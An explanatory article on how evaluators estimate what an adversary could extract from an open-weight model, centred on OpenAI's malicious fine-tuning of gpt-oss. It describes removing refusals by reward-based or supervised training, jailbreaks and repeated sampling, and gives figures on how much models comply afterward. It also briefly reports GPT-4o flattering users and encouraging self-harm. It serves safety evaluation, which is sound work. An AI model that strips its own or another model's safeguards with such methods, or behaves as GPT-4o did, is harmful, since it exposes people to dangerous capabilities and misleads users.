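# Estimating what an adversary could get out of an AI model by fine-tuning, tools and repeated sampling

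## Why testing the released model is not enough

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The fullest public case on this subject is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the company released in August 2025 and which has about 117 billion weights. Before releasing such a model, a developer needs to know its capability ceiling, which is the best performance a given adversary could get from it within stated limits on money, skill, data and time. Evaluators estimate the ceiling by elicitation, which is any effort to draw out more of what a model can do, whether by training, prompting, tools or extra computation.

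Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset, to shift its parameters toward some new behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The rule can reward correct answers, but it can also reward compliance with requests that the developer had trained the model to refuse. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop without changing its parameters. It runs the command or opens the web page specified in the model's output, feeds back the result, and prompts the model for its next step.

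A developer that serves a closed model from its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face at the time of the paper. A developer can take down its own copy of an open model, but everyone else's copies keep working, and users can switch off any filters shipped with the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the weights are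 out, determined attackers could fine-tune past the refusals or train directly for harm, and the company could neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

The remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, chiefly a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly estimated harm by measuring how often their models refused unsafe prompts, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study behind the gpt-oss release. But the released model's refusal rate doesn't measure how good its answers would be if it complied, and fine-tuning can make it comply. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive modification, notes that evaluating only the original model may give too favourable a picture. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues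 knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to treat such tests as a necessary step, on the ground that they are releasing a range of possible modified versions rather than a single system.

### The elicitation gap

Suppose a model scores D on a named task T in the form its developer released, and E on the same task after an evaluator has spent a budget B on drawing out its abilities. The elicitation gap is the difference:

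G(T, B) = E(T, B) − D(T)

The formula includes the task and the budget because the same model can have a large gap on one test and none on another, and more effort can widen the gap on either. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation settings is only a claim about a test configuration.

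Even D has to be measured with care, because users of gpt-oss-120b can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort by changing a word in the instructions. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model card gives scores of 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high, both without tools, a difference of 42 points with no extra training. An evaluator who took the low setting as the default would report a large gap that any user could close by changing the setting. Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss at the highest setting throughout, so their before-and-after comparisons exclude this effect.

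The gap has four parts. Some of it comes from removing refusals, where the released model could already do the task but declined. Some is skill that further training adds. Some comes from tools, such as a browser that finds a fact missing from the model's memory. The rest comes from more attempts, when the adversary runs the model many times and keeps a success or takes a vote. If an evaluator makes these changes one after another and writes down the score at each stage, from s₀ for the released model to s₄ with everything in place, the gap is a plain sum:

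G = (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) + (s₄ − s₃)

where the brackets stand, in order, for refusals, skill, tools and attempts.

When an evaluator adds elicitation methods one at a time, the gains add up to the total improvement, but the gain credited to each method depends on the order. Suppose a model refuses every question on a test and scores 0. Without its refusals it scores 30, and with a browser as well it scores 45. An evaluator who removes the refusals first will credit 30 points to that step and 15 to the browser. One who adds the browser first will see no gain from it, since the model still refuses everything, and will then credit all 45 points to removing the refusals. Gringras and Salahshoor make the general point that elicitation factors interact and can compensate for one another. Gains are even harder to attribute when training includes the tool. Wallace and colleagues taught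 their biology model to browse in the same run that trained it on biology data, so a before-and-after comparison of that run alone cannot show how much of any gain came from biology skill and how much from browsing.

It still matters which part accounts for more of the gap, because that affects how many people can close it. Removing refusals is cheap and widely understood, so almost anyone can close the gap if refusals account for most of it. Far fewer people can add skill that requires a long training run on expert data.

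### The assumed adversary

The ceiling depends on which adversary has the budget B. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically expert adversary with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and good knowledge of machine learning. This adversary can collect data in the dangerous domain and spend heavily on computing, for example a seven-figure sum in US dollars on GPU time. It cannot train a model of the same quality from scratch, but it can do a great deal of extra training on an existing one. OpenAI simulated this adversary with the reinforcement-learning software it uses for its own reasoning models, and called the exercise malicious fine-tuning.

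The assumed adversary's seven-figure budget is substantial even compared with the cost of training the model. According to the model card, the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative price of two dollars an hour, that run would cost $4.2 million, so an adversary with $1 million could buy roughly a quarter as much computing. Expertise, data and the experiments that come before a final run are probably bigger obstacles to building its own gpt-oss than the cost of the run itself.

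A low-resource actor has none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. But safeguards are easy to remove. Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Often the actor doesn't need to train anything, because thousands of text models can be downloaded with their safeguards already disabled. The most this actor can get is roughly the model's existing ability without its refusals, plus whatever free scaffolds and a modest number of attempts can add.

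A state, at the other end of the range, could hire domain specialists, collect data that no company holds, and pay for further pre-training, the broad early stage in which a model absorbs most of its knowledge. It might also train a comparable model itself, in which case the released weights would mainly save it time rather than give it a new ability. Wallace and colleagues say they aim to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do, but their test does not cover a well-funded state because they limit the budget and rule out training from scratch.

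These adversaries are also less separate than they look, because people can share weights. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, gives an example that it was not asked to consider. A biology start-up does major retraining for its own legitimate purposes and then publishes the retrained model. Anyone who downloads that version benefits from the start-up's spending for free. The most a low-resource actor could achieve therefore depends on what better-funded people choose to share as well as on the actor's own budget.

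### OpenAI's "High" threshold

To use a ceiling in a decision, a developer needs a threshold to compare it with. For gpt-oss, the threshold was the "High" capability level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left that category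 out because they judged gpt-oss far from High in it and thought extra fine-tuning unlikely to change this much.

The framework lets OpenAI deploy a model rated High if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Against malicious users, it lists refusals that withstand attack, monitoring of use, and access limited to people the company trusts. Once the weights are published, OpenAI can no longer monitor use or limit access, and users can fine-tune the model to weaken its refusals. An open-weight model therefore almost has to stay below High to be released.

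Outsiders know the definitions but not the scores that would meet them. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria and the reasoning behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. It later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR considered this the one high-urgency recommendation that OpenAI had only partly addressed.

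These definitions date from April 2025, and the models of that time are a poor guide to current ones. Wallace and colleagues wrote that all frontier models existing at the time were well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since assessed closed models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, it placed a model at Critical, the level above High, for the first time. By then the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

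### Why a "worst case" is a lower bound

Write M(B) for everything an adversary with budget B could do to the model: every choice of training data, every reward, every scaffold, every way of spending computation on repeated attempts. If S(m) is the score that method m would produce, the ceiling is the largest of these scores:

C(B) = max S(m), over all m in M(B)

No evaluator can try every method in M(B), so a real study tries a handful, m₁ to mₙ, and reports the best score among them. As long as the adversary could also have used each of those methods, the reported score is at most C(B), the best score across all of M(B), whatever the study calls its result. More effort can raise the score toward C(B), but evaluators can't tell from the score alone how far below C(B) it is.

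Random noise complicates this slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high by chance. More importantly, an evaluator may use means that a weaker actor lacks, so the result can exceed what that actor could achieve. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have, and they say this helps them estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. The same experiment can therefore overstate what a beginner could achieve alone while understating what an expert team could.

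OpenAI's documents refer both to maximum elicitation and to lower bounds. The model card describes "maximum elicitation conditions" for its biology tests, but says its hacking-challenge scores are probably lower bounds because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. The *Preparedness Framework* says that tests should approximate what the relevant adversary could extract, with fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. It also describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

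If a fine-tuned test version reaches a threshold, that more or less settles that an adversary with the same means could reach it too. If it falls short, the evaluators have learned only that the methods they tried were not enough in the time they had. For gpt-oss, that time was short in at least one respect. OpenAI told METR that a recommendation was in scope only if the company could carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain, whereas an adversary has no launch date to meet. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of research on tamper-resistant models, where the usual test stops after a fixed amount of hostile training, although anyone who holds the weights can train for longer.

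The ceiling also rises after testing ends. Scaffolds, training methods and public datasets improve and computing gets cheaper, so the same million dollars gives an adversary a larger M(B) each year, even if the weights are unchanged. In its framework, OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. If a reassessment is worrying, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can't recall the weights, but can use the findings to inform the next release and to warn the people who have to defend against the current one.

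## Training refusals away to separate unwillingness from inability

Most tests score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a low score can mean that the model can't answer the questions or only that it refused to.

Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions on a test and answers a share s of all the questions correctly. Write a for the share it would get right if it attempted every question. It might have failed all the questions it refused, or passed all of them, so

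s ≤ a ≤ s + r

A model that refuses 10% of a test's questions and scores 40% could have scored between 40% and 50% without refusing, which is close enough for many purposes. If it refuses every question, it could have scored anything from 0 to 100%. An evaluator could try to correct for partial refusal by dividing the score by the share of questions attempted. That works only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, and they may well not be, because developers specifically train models to refuse the most dangerous questions.

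Refusal rates on the same kind of test vary widely between models. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish a cyber benchmark on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Counting Claude's refusals as failures would have made it look less capable at hacking than GLM-5.2.

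The simplest way to correct for refusals is to repeat the request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused short cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a few repeats were enough to get past the refusals. If a model refuses each independent attempt with probability q, it refuses all n attempts with probability qⁿ. Five attempts therefore leave a 3% chance of getting only refusals from a model that refuses half the time, but a 95% chance from one that refuses 99% of the time.

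Evaluators can also use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. But a failed jailbreak doesn't rule out that a better one would have worked. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues more generally that testing a model through its inputs can give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, and proposes modifying the model itself as a complementary test.

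### OpenAI's anti-refusal model

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. It took only light tuning to produce an anti-refusal model, also called a helpful-only model, that refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts. Earlier researchers had removed safeguards from other open-weight models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

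The team also checked that the training had not damaged the model, using benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The anti-refusal model kept its ability there. The released gpt-oss-120b scores 80.1% on the Diamond subset of GPQA at high reasoning effort without tools, according to OpenAI's model card. GPQA is a good control because a model has little reason to refuse ordinary science questions, so lost ability would have been the likely cause of any drop in score after the training.

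GPQA is multiple-choice, however, and a model can still choose the right option after its writing has deteriorated. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 forum post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. The post's experiments altered the model's internal activity while it ran rather than fine-tuning it, so the result is only a reason for caution here. That caution matters most when the dangerous-domain test asks for long written answers.

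Removing refusals also makes comparisons between models fairer. Wallace and colleagues had cut back the biology text in gpt-oss's early training, so they wanted to know whether it had less biology knowledge than OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. They gave o4-mini anti-refusal training on the same data before comparing the two, and found similar biology scores. Without that step, a difference in scores might have arisen only because one model refused more often.

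### Gryphon Free Response

OpenAI built the Gryphon Free Response test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to ask for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. A language model grades each answer against a detailed rubric. Human experts score about 20%, so the rubric is evidently demanding.

The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. That result is consistent with any level of ability, by the inequality above. The model's score rose past the expert baseline during malicious fine-tuning.

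Refusals had been hiding a good deal of the model's ability, but the rise from zero to above 20% overstates how much, because the same training run also taught the model biology and browsing. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement on their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater skill, and they say that anti-refusal training and the browsing tool account for most of the biology model's gains.

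The zero would also have made gpt-oss look far less capable than the three other open-weight models in the study, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Those models could also refuse Gryphon questions, and Wallace and colleagues got around this with jailbreaks and by sampling repeatedly and discarding refusals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss then scored within noise of all three. The comparison may still understate the risk from those three models, since nobody had fine-tuned them for the test and their worst-case scores could be higher.

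The released model refused a substantial share of questions on only one of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, Gryphon. The other three mostly use harmless tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, as stand-ins for dangerous work, and a model can do these tasks without breaking its rules.

On the cyber tests, gpt-oss never refused. When r is 0, a equals s, so removing refusals could not raise the score. Wallace and colleagues give this as one reason why malicious fine-tuning raised the model's hacking scores so little. Their comparison model, o3, refused 0.7% of the time, so refusals could have lowered its single-attempt accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. They therefore used the released version of o3 for the cyber tests and a helpful-only version for biology. Hacking exercises are a normal part of security training, so a model's willingness to attempt them is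 weak evidence about how it would respond to a request to attack a real company.

### Supervised or reward-based removal

The training method used to remove refusals affects how much of a model's ability survives. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on three open-weight models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the supervised version, the model learned to imitate harmful example answers. In the reward-based version, it received the same questions without answers, and a separate model scored each of its replies for harmfulness. Both methods used the same hardware and roughly similar training times, with every run taking about an hour or less. The paper tested the supervised method at three strengths.

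They measured compliance as the share of replies that an automated moderator judged unsafe on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous requests. For retained ability they used GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), among other tests. They also built WMDP-evil, which takes questions on hazardous specialist knowledge and rewords them so that the malicious purpose is explicit. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were as follows, in per cent:

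| Version | Unsafe replies | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 5.8 | 89.4 | 57.2 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, gentle | 30.0 | 87.6 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
| Supervised, moderate | 65.5 | 33.2 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Supervised, strong | 68.1 | 49.4 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| Reward-based | 78.6 | 89.2 | 57.1 | 65.3 |

Gentle supervised training preserved the model's abilities but left most of its refusals in place. Stronger training removed more refusals but seriously damaged those abilities. The model trained with rewards complied most often, and its scores on ordinary tests barely fell. Reward-based training had a similar effect on the other two models, raising their rates of unsafe replies to 72.5% and 83.7% while lowering their MMLU-Pro scores by about one point or less.

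Supervised training involved less of a trade-off on the 8-billion-parameter model. Gentle supervised training brought its share of unsafe replies to 69.0% with no loss in school mathematics, but the model then scored only 29.8% on WMDP-evil, compared with 50.1% after reward-based training.

A likely reason for the difference is that supervised training teaches a model to copy the style and quality of the example answers as well as to comply. Reward-based training works on the model's own replies, so it can change whether the model answers without changing as much about how it answers. If so, better example answers might have narrowed the gap. Feng and colleagues also tried only three strengths of supervised training, on models far smaller than gpt-oss. Their experiment supports using reward-based training to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't prove that supervised training must do damage.

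### How lost ability lowers the estimate

Suppose that after an attempt to remove refusals, the model still refuses a share r′ of the test, and the training has cost it d points of ability. If the remaining refusals fall evenly across the questions, the measured score is

s′ = (1 − r′)(a − d)

Leftover refusals and lost ability both push s′ below a. Suppose a model could answer 40% of a dangerous-domain test, and its developer would withhold it if it scored 30% or more. If the training removes every refusal but also lowers the model's score by 15 points, the test version scores 25% and the developer releases the model. An adversary who can remove the refusals without reducing ability then gets 40%.

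The WMDP-evil scores show how large this error can be. After strong supervised training, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with most dangerous requests but scored 11.8%, below the released model's 15.0%. An evaluator who had tried only that method would have concluded that the model knew very little. After reward-based training on the same questions, it scored 65.3%. The reward was for harmfulness rather than correct answers, so most of that knowledge was probably already in the released model.

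A control test can reveal the damage, but the evaluator can't correct for it by adding the lost points back to other test scores, because the loss varies between tests. Moderate supervised training lowered the same model's score by 56 points in school mathematics but only 8 in general knowledge. For the same reason, an intact GPQA score is reassuring about gpt-oss but doesn't show how well it kept every skill an adversary might want. It is safer to remove refusals in several ways and, among the versions that comply, use the one that lost the least capability.

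### The August 2026 study

*TamperBench*, a paper by researchers at the University of Waterloo, the AI security group FAR.AI and other institutions, tested this on a wider range of models. It appeared at a data-mining conference in August 2026. The researchers modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 training configurations for each pairing of model and method. They then kept the most harmful version whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than 10% from its original value.

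Every model had at least one version that passed this filter and complied with dangerous requests. The study scored replies from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were. The worst case was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the 21 models were variants of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against misuse or tampering, and these also complied.

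Most of the methods in the study were forms of supervised fine-tuning, so with enough searching, supervised training can remove refusals with only a modest loss of ability. This qualifies the result from Feng and colleagues. But the search has to take ability into account. When the researchers dropped the 10% limit and looked only for the version that seemed most harmful, one method cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. With the limit, the score could not have fallen below about 53%.

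"Without losing ability" therefore means losing at most a tenth of the score on one general test, MMLU-Pro. This test is a reasonable stand-in for the others. When its score fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But losing a tenth could still matter for a model close to a threshold. A convincing reply can also be wrong, so the harmfulness score measures willingness better than it measures dangerous skill.

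Low scores can have causes other than refusal or ignorance. One of the hardened Llama models scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before the researchers attacked it, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Eight points of that difference arose because the model didn't give answers in the requested format. Evaluators measuring ability need to look for such errors as well as refusals.

The models in the main experiment were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, although the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* called them leading models. In early tests of one supervised method on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter relative, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. These tests gave no sign that greater size protects a model, which fits OpenAI's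 experience with the still larger gpt-oss-120b.

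## What incremental reinforcement learning can and cannot add

Once a model complies with every request, an adversary can try to make it better at the dangerous task. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on incremental reinforcement learning for this, which is further reward-based training on a model that has already completed its normal training. How much this training adds depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds at the task. Researchers disagree about whether it can create new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

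### The training loop

OpenAI has not disclosed the algorithm it used on gpt-oss. A widely used public one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. It works as follows:

1. The model attempts each task in a batch several times. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question.
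2. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. If a program can check the result, as with a maths problem or a hacking exercise, the reward can simply be 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same task. This gives the attempt's advantage, which is positive if the attempt did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.
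5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the loop starts again.

For a group of attempts at one task, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any mistakes in an attempt that ended well. GRPO also restrains each update. It gives no extra credit for pushing a word's probability up or down by more than a set proportion, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

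A model that trains for too long can start to memorise its training tasks instead of getting better at the skill. Evaluators therefore save copies of the model during training, test them on tasks not used in training, and keep the copy that scores best. Wallace and colleagues used Cybench, a public set of exercises, to choose the copy from their hacking run. The final score has to come from a separate set of tasks that was used neither to train the model nor to choose the copy.

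### Tasks the model never solves

If a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones.

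If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero, so the task has no effect on what the model learns from rewards. The same is true if all eight succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest tasks, where the model most needs new methods, are the most likely to produce groups in which every attempt fails.

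If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts produce any learning. At 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand does. Reward-based training is therefore good at amplifying what a model sometimes does, but struggles where the model never succeeds. A reward of zero also doesn't show what was missing. If the model lacks a fact that the task requires, it has to guess the fact or look it up before training can reinforce its use.

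### The evidence that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known sceptical study. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

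Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves problem X in 10% of its attempts and problem Y in 2%. Training raises the success rate on X to 90% but lowers the rate on Y to zero, so the average single-attempt score rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only X.

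A model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original models' correct answers to the hardest problems. On one school mathematics benchmark, the original model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used correct reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance. The researchers also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems.

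Some 2026 results support this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small maths model went from wrong to right on 29 school problems after training, but the original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. However, these problems were fairly easy, and the original model got them right in about a quarter of its attempts, so they were a poor test of whether training adds new abilities.

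### The evidence for new ability

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. NVIDIA's 2025 project ProRL ran reinforcement learning for longer than usual, and NVIDIA says the additional steps could expand what models were able to solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the expansion appeared on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the original model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports its own experiments on artificial problems that call for unfamiliar strategies, in which a model trained in stages fully solved one family of problems.

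It is hard to know whether an apparently new skill was already present in a model trained on a large part of the internet. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on a puzzle with known rules. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter by replacing groups of letters, one rule at a time. They then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarded only correctly formatted solutions that ended in the target letter. On harder puzzles, a solution that used one rule at a time would exceed the model's output limit, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts that combined several steps.

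On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 puzzles, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easier levels. It probably learned shortcuts on puzzles it sometimes solved, then reused them on puzzles it had never solved. In this way, training on easier tasks can improve performance on a task that the model fails too consistently to learn from directly.

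Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a version of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then stalled. Those attempts often contained invalid steps, which the model copied along with the useful ones. GRPO also learns from failures, so it can make a step less likely if that step appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing 4-billion-parameter language model, to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 circuits each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. However, the main obstacle in both experiments was the limit on output length. The models learned to compress steps they could already perform, which is a narrower achievement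 than learning a task for which they lacked the basic skills.

### How both can be right

Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley found both patterns in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. The most common result was a higher single-attempt score and a lower pass@1024, as the sceptics would expect. But on the BoxNet puzzle, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, maths training raised the model's single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

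Cheng and colleagues explain both results by proposing that training makes some problem-solving strategies more common and others rarer. The model solves more problems within a given number of attempts when a rare but useful strategy becomes more common, and it stops solving a problem when training suppresses the only strategy that works on it. In a sample of 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original might still have used that strategy given more attempts.

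The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. Suppose a model solves a task once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs it 1,024 times has about a 1% chance of seeing a success and will probably conclude that it can't do the task. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, a success within 1,024 attempts is almost certain. One researcher could say that training amplified an existing ability, and another could say that it created a new one. The distinction hardly matters to an adversary who lacks the computing power for hundreds of thousands of attempts.

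Success rates on long tasks can rise especially fast, because success depends on every step. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model completes the whole task 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex abilities this way, by making a model better at simpler subtasks it can already solve.

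But a model can be good at every step of a task and still fail to learn how to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes three starting points. If complete solutions already appear among the model's attempts, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If the model can perform the steps but rarely combines them, it may first need easier tasks, partial rewards or a few examples. If it can't perform the steps, it needs to learn them, probably from additional data. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that could reliably perform every step did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough to produce some initial successes, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

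Cai and colleagues found the same on real mathematics problems. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then had each model learn from a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability before going through reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new abilities by imitating a stronger one, but Wallace and colleagues saw no improvement when they had gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful hacking attempts.

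Reinforcement learning is weak on tasks the model has not solved, but an adversary can combine it with other methods. How much this weakness matters depends on whether the adversary can get good examples from experts or a stronger model. For a dangerous task that few people can do, such examples may be the hardest thing to get.

### What this means for the ceiling

If reinforcement learning only sharpens, evaluators can learn something about the limit without doing any of it. They can remove the model's refusals, run it many times on each task and measure how often at least one attempt succeeds. On this view, for large k,

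trained model's pass@1 ≤ original model's pass@k

A low pass@k would then be reassuring, since training would have little to amplify. A high pass@k would show that training could raise the single-attempt score a lot, though not that it will. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and with every one the trained model's single-attempt score was still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

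This shortcut does not work for multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. It is more useful when an answer is hard to guess, as in programming or recovering a hidden string in a hacking exercise.

Even a model that never succeeds at a task during an evaluation may succeed often enough for training to reinforce. If a model fails 256 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, nearly half of all groups of 64 attempts would contain at least one success. Training also involves far more attempts than a typical evaluation. Each of the main runs by Cheng and colleagues had 200 steps, with 512 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, or about 1.6 million attempts. If the success rate across those tasks were one in 10,000, such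 a run would still produce about 160 successes.

If reinforcement learning can create abilities, the original model's pass@k doesn't limit how capable it can become with training. Evaluators then have to do the training themselves, and the result will depend on how long they train and whether they include easier tasks that lead up to the dangerous one. In the experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a forecast based on 1,024 failed attempts per puzzle would have been badly wrong.

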